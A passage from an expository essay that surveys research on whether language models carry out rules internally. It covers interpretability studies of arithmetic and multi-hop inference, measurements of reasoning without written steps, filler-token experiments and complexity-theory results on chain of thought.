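Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, copes with this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and analyzed its activations at each digit of the answer. Their explanation rests on a quantity they call the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right, then

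$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and the carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. That gives Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and a carry of 1.

The exact carry is a whole number, but in Qwen's activations Wen and colleagues found something closer to Φ itself. Cases with the same column sum lie along a path, ordered by their carry potential, and cases close to the next whole number lie close to the next digit. They suggest that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error has a standard deviation of σ and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

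$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Mistakes should therefore cluster where Φ is almost a whole number, and they did. The curve fitted the observed error rates well, with σ at about 0.05. At Φ = 1.51, that makes a wrong carry practically impossible. Change the last number in the example from 136 to 184, and Φ becomes 1.99. The formula now puts the risk at 42%, although the sum is no harder for a person with a pencil.

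An intervention by Wen and colleagues supports this account. They pushed the model's activations along the path toward a higher or lower carry. A small push changed the digit in borderline cases, while typical cases needed a larger one. They also used two probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the activations, and calculated the digit from these readings. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry made 96.0% of the digits correct, compared with 90.5% when they instead replaced the column sum reading with the true sum. The model adds single columns quite reliably, and most of its errors come from the carry.

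These errors can be located, but they are not the ones the school method would produce. In that method, a carry of 1 is equally certain whether the columns to the right add up to 1.51 or 1.99. Qwen seems to have learned a general but approximate method. Its precision is also limited, because a difference of 1 in the column two places to the right changes Φ by 0.01, a fifth of the typical error. Qwen should therefore fail on sums that depend on a long chain of carries, however many examples it is given. Wen and colleagues studied mainly addition and mainly the last layer, so they have described the estimate but not the circuit that produces it.

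### The same sum in digits, words and code

A rule for addition shouldn't depend on how the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues tested whether this holds in three Llama models, using problems written as plain arithmetic, Python code and short stories. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, and kept those that ranked high in all three. The models still added and subtracted almost normally with about 100 to 500 of these neurons active per layer and the other late-layer neurons set to their average values. Removing the shared neurons made addition and subtraction break down, while removing an equally large random group had little effect.

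The models were still sensitive to format. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of products right in Python, 75.4% in plain arithmetic and 65.3% in stories, even though no answer exceeded 999. Naganna and colleagues picked problems the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit, which sometimes gets into the wrong state.

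The experiment does not quite support that conclusion. The copied activations came from layer 16 onward, and a probe can read the answer in this model from layer 19 onward, so some of them may simply have contained the finished answer. The evidence that the same neurons matter in every format is stronger than the evidence that they do the same calculation in each. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably.

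Juan and colleagues compared typed problems with pictures of the same problems. The directions that control a typed answer worked about half as well on pictures as the pictures' own directions did. After a single rotation and rescaling, they worked 91% as well. The model therefore arranges numbers in the same way in both cases, but along different directions. This fits the idea that it first works out the number and only later deals with how to express it.

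Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with a learned procedure. In five open models, problems in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") used similar circuits, which were largely separate from those for grammar. They also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 comes first, which anyone following the rules of arithmetic has to decide before calculating. The circuit for answering this question was of limited use for calculating, and the circuit for calculating was not enough to answer the question fully. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't break an expression into steps at all and may compute several terms at once. They don't go further than suspecting this, because a model could determine the order one way when calculating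 and another way when asked about it.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same problem arises in multi-step inference, which combines facts instead of numbers. A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or "Dallas" and "capital" may have appeared near "Austin" so often in its training data that it needs no intermediate step.

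Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one through Texas and a weaker one directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the path through Texas, they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. They traced the paths in a simplified substitute for the model, and they estimate that this method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

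A rule in the full sense has variables, places that any content can fill, whereas knowing that Austin is the capital of Texas is a matter of memory. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for variables in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. They gave it groups of unrelated words, so it had to pick up the pattern instead of relying on the words themselves. After "dog cup dog", "pen sky pen", "hat sun", for example, the next word should be "hat", because the third word in every group repeats the first.

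Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers label each word with its role in the group, A or B, so that the examples become A B A. Heads in the middle layers use this pattern of roles to predict that an A comes next. Later heads find the word that has the role A, which is "hat", and output it. When Yang and colleagues transferred the outputs of these heads between prompts with different patterns, the model's predictions changed in the way this explanation implies.

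This mechanism comes closer to a rule than anything found in arithmetic, because its middle step works on roles rather than particular words. It also answers the old objection that neural networks can't represent variables at all. The experiment tests new words thoroughly, but its patterns are only three words long, so it provides little evidence about longer ones.

### Unspoken steps in Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study of recent models. The team looked for concepts that Claude could put into words but had not written.

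Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the activations in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the activations in the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. For small changes, the shift is nearly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

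$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token, to get a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, a word ranks high if the activations generally make the model likely to produce it, now or later, even if it never does so in this text. The same calculation gives each token a direction in the activations, so the researchers can remove one word from the activations and put in another.

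Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, the model answered 6 instead of 8. This would prove little if the direction for "spider" already contained a trace of "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

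Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a further test with 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found the activations for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split them into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they prevented the change from reaching the readable part.

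Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports a test of whether different tasks draw on the same concept. Replacing the concept "France" with "China" changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Results were more mixed in the full study, which covers 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

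The researchers got better results on arithmetic when they only read the activations. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and separate interventions confirmed that these layers mattered. Kisako and colleagues looked for this step-by-step order in much smaller models and did not find it.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the readable concepts by deleting the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the intact model was about to write. In the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse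 than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text held information that the activations no longer could.

A model may not use a concept for a task even when the lens can read it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when it was asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Continuing a text evidently relies on other activations, which the lens doesn't show.

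### How far the lens can be trusted

The lens has one direction per token, so it can show only concepts that fit into a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the lens gives an unordered list. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to guess how the model connects them. This is a serious limitation for studying rules, because a rule consists of such connections. The lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in later layers it sometimes gives lists that the researchers can't interpret.

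These weaknesses make the failed swaps hard to interpret. Claude may not use a shared concept in those cases, or it may use one that the lens only partly captures. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open for number words. A 40% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often Claude answers questions by combining facts, or how well it does so.

Outsiders have mostly been impressed, with reservations. The word lists are easy to reproduce. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applied the lens to the small open model Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" at the top of the list in layers 22 to 24. It treats the France results as good evidence that different tasks reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. It also cautions that stronger deletions can damage the model's fluency, so the division between reasoning and routine is not absolute.

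The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark. They helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it, and Anthropic invited their commentary. The team also added some analyses in response to their questions. Much of the commentary is about consciousness, but one point is relevant to whether Claude follows rules. They note that the brain can sustain a thought by feeding activity back through the same circuits, whereas a model's activations pass through each layer once, which limits how many steps it can carry out without writing them down.

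Claude's two-step answers are among the best-supported cases of real inference in a large model, judged by the test of intermediate values. There is less evidence about how widely the mechanism applies, because the questions mostly combine two familiar facts. Nobody has yet shown that it would handle chains of any length.

### When a collection of heuristics amounts to a rule

These findings are hard to sort into procedures and heuristics, because enough heuristics, properly combined, can be exact. For example, the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000. A network with one group of neurons for each of these three remainders would always be right within that range, though each group on its own would leave dozens of candidates. Claude 3.5 Haiku's combination of rough size and last digit works on the same principle.

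A collection of heuristics is exact if it covers every case and the right answer always gets the most support. Llama-3-8B's heuristics for multiplication clearly don't meet this standard. The model gets a quarter of the products below 1,000 wrong in plain arithmetic, but does much better when the same products are written in Python. Someone who knew a rule for multiplication would not improve so much because of the notation.

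Like the clues for 347 × 28, a collection that is exact on small numbers may also fail on large ones. The rough estimate must stay within 5 of the true sum, so it has to become more precise as the numbers get longer, but the network has a fixed number of neurons. Nanda's network has the same limit, despite its elegant method. If a complete rule of arithmetic must work on inputs of any size, researchers have not found one inside a single forward pass.

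People don't meet that standard in their heads either. They memorize a small table of products and carry out the rule by applying the table repeatedly on paper. Heuristics that are reliable for single digits could serve as such a table in a model, provided that something else applies them in the right order and keeps the results. Inside the network, only the remaining layers can do that.

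## How much a model can work out without writing

Researchers can test how much work fits into those layers by making a model answer immediately, with no written steps and no tools. They learn less about how the model reaches its answer than they would from an intervention, but they can test thousands of questions and include the newest commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

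### Three minutes of human work

The broadest test so far is *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe how they and their colleagues ran 14 models on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other fields. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Prompts and output restrictions kept them from writing any reasoning before the answer.

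The team reports the results as time horizons, a measure popularized by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The team therefore needed to know how long a person would take on every question, using a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones.

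The team then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as questions get longer. If a question takes a person $t$ minutes, the model's chance of answering it correctly is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}, \qquad t_{50} = e^{-b/a}$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the model's record, and the time horizon is $t_{50}$, the time at which the curve crosses one half. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

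Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens instead of human time. They had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens. GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily perform 1,500 tokens' worth of steps in its activations, since it may recall something that o3-mini had to work out, or use a shortcut that o3-mini lacks.

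The three-minute figure is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, gives its 95% interval as 0.84 to 62 minutes. The estimated human times are one weakness, but they affect the trend less. If Opus 4.7 had doubled every task's estimated time, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. The trend also roughly held when the team used only questions with measured human times.

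Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who also worked on *Think Fast*, had found something similar for mathematics alone. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he also had a language model estimate the human times, and those estimates were for a different group of people, students who had qualified for a hard American mathematics exam.

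Models' horizons grow faster when they can write and act. METR reported that the horizon doubles every 182 days on software tasks that models carry out as agents, with a chain of thought. At that rate it quadruples in a year, while the horizon for silent answers only doubles. Progress on METR's tasks may also have sped up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

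Ward and colleagues note that the two trends separated after GPT-4. Their explanation is that most gains since then have come from reasoning in writing, not from more reasoning within a forward pass. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. METR's agents also run code and read the results, so tools and harnesses may account for part of the difference. Software projects are also a different kind of work from short questions.

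### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, silent answers seemed to be improving faster than the earlier trend had predicted. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra included a competition mathematics test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute measured a silent time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

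*Think Fast* tested Astra on 37 of its 43 benchmarks but had trouble calculating a horizon. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, so the fitted success curve hardly fell. It reached 50% for tasks that take people 2.5 hours, but this estimate had no useful upper limit. The paper then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Its best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

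When a reader asked for evidence to support the assumption of total failure, the team answered that Astra already does badly on several benchmarks with much shorter tasks. That makes some failures on long tasks likely, but not a score of zero, so the estimate in minutes depends heavily on the assumption. The raw scores are better evidence of progress. Astra scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks, though the team used a new prompt for Astra that helped it give silent answers.

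| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Of the tasks in the table, the lookups come closest to a plain test of rule-following. Each result determines the next lookup, and Astra made no mistakes with up to ten lookups in a row. This shows that a current model can apply the same simple operation several times without writing anything down. The result doesn't conflict with the limit on serial computation, because ten steps can fit into one forward pass if the network is deep enough.

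KenKen and sudoku also have simple rules, yet Astra usually fails at them. The follow-up estimates Astra's horizon at 15 seconds for KenKen and 24 minutes for competition mathematics. A person may spend most of those 24 minutes looking for an idea that leads to the answer in a few steps. Filling in a number grid takes little insight, but each entry depends on earlier ones, and a wrong guess may have to be undone. If this explains the gap, minutes of human work are a poor measure of how many steps a model can carry out in a forward pass.

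A horizon set at a 50% success rate is also a poor measure of reliability, which matters for carrying out rules. Even with the imaginary benchmarks, Astra's curve is so flat that its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks short enough for a person to do in about a minute and a half.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

A model can do better when it processes more tokens before answering, even if they add no information. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt tested this on 907 mostly easy math competition problems, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 had to reply with just a number, and got 45% right. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, it got 51%. Strings of dots, dummy text like "lorem ipsum", and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

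The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, because Greenblatt compared the same model on the same problems. The instructions told the model that the filler gave it extra space to process the problem, and a reader suggested that this wording might have caused the gain. Greenblatt changed the wording, and the results stayed about the same.

Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler or repetition unless they had been trained to, as the models in the dots study that Merrill co-wrote had been. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first model Greenblatt found to benefit without such training. Newer models don't always benefit. Repeating the problem raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 25% to 33%, but filler made no clear difference, and neither method helped GPT-5.1. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra than for Opus 4.5. The follow-up to *Think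 Fast* reports that counting to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

Since the filler is empty, the benefit presumably comes from the additional positions at which the network computes. With $h_{\ell,t}$ again denoting the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, each layer works from the one before it:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

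A result in one layer can affect only later layers, at the same position or a later one. Adding 300 filler tokens gives every layer 300 more positions to calculate at, but it adds no layers, so the model can't do any more steps in a row. Unlike a chain of thought, filler can't carry a result back to the first layer, because its content is fixed before the model starts.

One of Greenblatt's computer-generated arithmetic problems shows the difference. In ordinary notation, with the half-brackets meaning "round down", it reads

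$$(77 - (-56)) - \left(-65 - \left\lfloor \frac{-35 \times 23}{30} \right\rfloor \times (-68)\right)$$

The model can work out 77 − (−56) = 133 at one position while it multiplies −35 by 23 at another. The multiplication starts a chain of five operations that must happen in order, giving −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and finally 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Extra positions can take over the calculation of 133, but they can't shorten that chain. They could still help indirectly, for example by providing room to compute more clues about the answer's size and last digit. A collection of heuristics should benefit from this room because the heuristics can run in parallel.

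Repeating the problem may have a further advantage. Attention reaches only backward, so the model can use the whole problem at every position in the second copy, but only part of it while reading the first. This might explain why repetition tends to work better than filler in weaker models. But nobody has yet traced what the networks do at these extra positions, and Greenblatt says his results are compatible with filler helping only with arithmetic.

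Memorized answers can't explain much of the effect. The arithmetic problems combine six to eight random whole numbers between −99 and 99, so almost none of them can have appeared in training. Opus 4.5 solved 46% of them after one reading and 60% after ten. For the competition problems, Greenblatt checked for memorization indirectly, by looking at whether accuracy fell as the problems got harder. On several well-known collections, Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% correctly without writing out any steps and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which strongly suggests that it remembered the answers. He therefore put together a less familiar set, on which accuracy fell steadily with difficulty. The model may still have remembered some answers in this set. The octopus problem, for example, asks for the number of ways to pair up eight things, and the answer, 105, is a standard result.

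Written reasoning helped far more than filler text such as counting. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems, twice as many as it solved without written reasoning. More filler would not have helped as much, because counting to 3,000 gave slightly lower accuracy than counting to 300.

### Chaining facts silently

Steps are easier to count in questions that combine several facts. To name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

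Researchers long disagreed about whether models could combine facts without writing out the steps, partly because a model can also answer from a memorized link, like the one from Dallas to Austin. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To rule out memorized links, they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

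*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test with invented facts, which no model could have seen before. After training on these facts, models including GPT-4o failed to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure may reflect how models store facts learned late in training more than an inability to chain facts.

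For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt went back to real facts and linked them in unlikely ways, so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. These are the best results he reports for three models, with filler for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4:

| | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
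| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model did about as well as chance. The figures for Gemini are less certain, because Google offers no way to turn Gemini's reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but he can't rule out that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

It makes a large difference whether a model can recall the facts it needs at the same time or must work out one before looking up the next. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. The model can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age plus the number of faces on a cube. The model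 must add 76 and 6 before it can look up element 82, which is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

A larger set of such questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right but named the matching element only 7% of the time. This is the expected result if a model can do many steps in parallel without writing, but only a few in sequence. Greenblatt expected an even bigger advantage for adding many facts over chaining them, so the number of sequential steps is probably not the only difficulty.

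Recall seems to be another limit. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 chained three lookups correctly every time and four lookups more than 75% of the time. The chain was as long as before, but the model could copy each result from the text instead of remembering it. Recall may limit the model because a network recalls many facts in particular layers. If it recalls the first fact too late, the activations have already passed the layers that could supply the second.

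These scores may understate what the models can do, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in normal use. For sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 65% when the prompt stated the question once and gave no examples. Stating the same question five times raised the score to 85%, so 20 percentage points depended on how the prompt presented the task. Adding ten solved examples before the repeated question gave about the same score.

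The limit has also risen since Greenblatt's tests. In informal trials, GPT-6 Astra has answered some newly written questions that require chaining four or five facts, though not reliably. Some researchers suspect that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once, while OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model overall. Looping would allow the model to take more steps in a row without writing. If it recalled one fact only in a late layer, it could still use that fact on the next pass through the layers that recall the next one.

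## What the written steps contribute

In an ordinary model, a written step takes a result from the last layer back to the first, as looping might do in Astra. Theorists have worked out how much this can add in principle, but experiments have given mixed results on whether models use their steps this way.

### Why one forward pass runs out of steps

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so a circuit's speed depends on its depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A transformer resembles a circuit, and its fixed number of layers limits its depth.

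The theorems about this limit use two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A problem is in NC1 if circuits can solve it with at most two inputs per gate and a depth that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, and the theorems assume this.

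*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0. Such results concern very long inputs and can mislead about inputs of practical length. For example, a single layer has been enough in practice to learn parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of 1s. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) says that transformers provably can't compute parity at any scale, but the proof behind this claim covers simplified forms of attention.

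### Five objects and a long list of shuffles

A version of the ball-and-cups puzzle seems to lie beyond TC0. Five objects lie in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a series of shuffles. Each shuffle is written as five digits, where the first digit is the old place of the object that moves to first place, the second digit is the old place of the object that moves to second place, and so on. The shuffle 23154 turns ABCDE into BCAED. Then 21345 swaps the first two objects to give CBAED, and 51234 moves the last object to the front to give DCBAE.

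Several people working in parallel can be faster than this. One person combines the first two shuffles into a single shuffle while another combines the third and fourth, and so on, so each round halves the list. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the problem is in NC1.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five shuffled objects is also as hard as any problem in NC1, because shallow circuits can translate every other problem in the class into a list of such shuffles. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth TC0 circuit can solve the cup puzzle for lists of every length, which explains the limit on silent answers. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds, for the same algebraic reason that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula.

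The theorem doesn't specify the length at which a given network fails. A large model has dozens of layers, so in principle it might complete the twenty rounds needed for a million shuffles without writing out steps, but it can't do this for sequences of every length.

### One more step per token

Writing out the steps removes the difficulty because the model records the new order after each shuffle, so it needs only the previous line and the next shuffle to write the next line. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this by proving that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. Each token is the output of one gate. The model uses its position in the text to determine which gate comes next and where its inputs are, attention fetches the two input values from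 earlier in the text, and the small network in the layer computes the result. That result becomes a new input token, so the model can use all its layers again for the next gate. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which becomes proportional to the length of the chain.

How much the network gains depends on how many tokens it may write. For an input of length $n$, Merrill and Sabharwal distinguish four cases:

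| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything that requires reading the input once while keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the shuffles |
| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time |

Very short chains add so little because a wide enough network could check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose steps fit together. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different chains. A thousand such tokens allow far too many to check this way.

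Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in two kinds of ordinary school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both using whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. Under the same assumption about TC0 and NC1, a network of fixed depth can't answer these directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. With written steps, five layers are enough for expressions of any length, and four for the equations. In their experiments, networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also worked on longer inputs than they had seen in training.

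Training on written solutions gives a network more information as well as more steps, so Li and colleagues tested whether the information alone was enough. They trained some networks on the same intermediate results as the networks that wrote a chain. These networks had to predict the order after each shuffle but could never read their predictions back. Accuracy without a chain was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects. The networks with a chain solved the task well, so the benefit came from feeding the results back in.

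The theorems show what a network could do with the right weights, but not whether training would find those weights. Li and colleagues' proof also allows a different network for each input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal's uses an idealized form of attention.

### A computer built into the weights

An engineer can choose a transformer's weights instead of finding them through training. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a computer that Tzamos and others at the company Percepta built inside a transformer. It takes a C program converted into tokens and executes it by writing out the steps, without calling an outside tool. It does this reliably for millions of steps.

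A program constantly has to look up values that it stored earlier, and in this case they are somewhere in a text of perhaps a million tokens. A developer writing as austegard.com, who checked the design, explains the solution in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* Each attention head works in only two dimensions, and memory addresses become points on a parabola. For instance, address $i$ can have the key $(i, i^2)$ and a request for address $q$ the query $(2q, -1)$. Attention compares them by multiplying and adding:

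$$2qi - i^2 = q^2 - (i - q)^2$$

The score is highest when $i = q$, so the head finds the right address exactly. Since the points lie on a curve that always bends the same way, the software running the model can find the highest score by repeatedly halving the search range. For a million tokens, that takes about twenty comparisons instead of a million.

The construction shows that the transformer architecture allows a model to follow rules exactly for millions of written steps. It isn't evidence that language models do so, because people wrote the interpreter and then converted it into weights. Balter and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that Tzamos exaggerates in motivating the project with the claim that multiplying two numbers is nearly impossible for language models without tools.

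RASP is a programming language whose commands mirror the operations of a transformer. Researchers can compile any RASP program into a transformer, but recovering a program from trained weights is harder. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method for doing this. The method recovered readable programs from transformers that were trained on simple algorithmic tasks and also worked on longer inputs than they had seen. So training can find such programs, at least for simple tasks.

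### Gains mainly in mathematics and logic

If written steps help by adding serial computation, they should help most with problems that consist of many exact steps. Zayne Sprague and colleagues tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding a path in a graph, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

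The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Writing out steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on grade-school math problems, but made almost no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

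Sprague and colleagues then split the work into planning and execution. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means recognizing that the true number, if Kelly is right, is 48 / 1.2, and execution means calculating that this is 40. The models first wrote a plan, as a Python program for math problems or as logical formulas for logic problems. They then gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a program that computed the answer.

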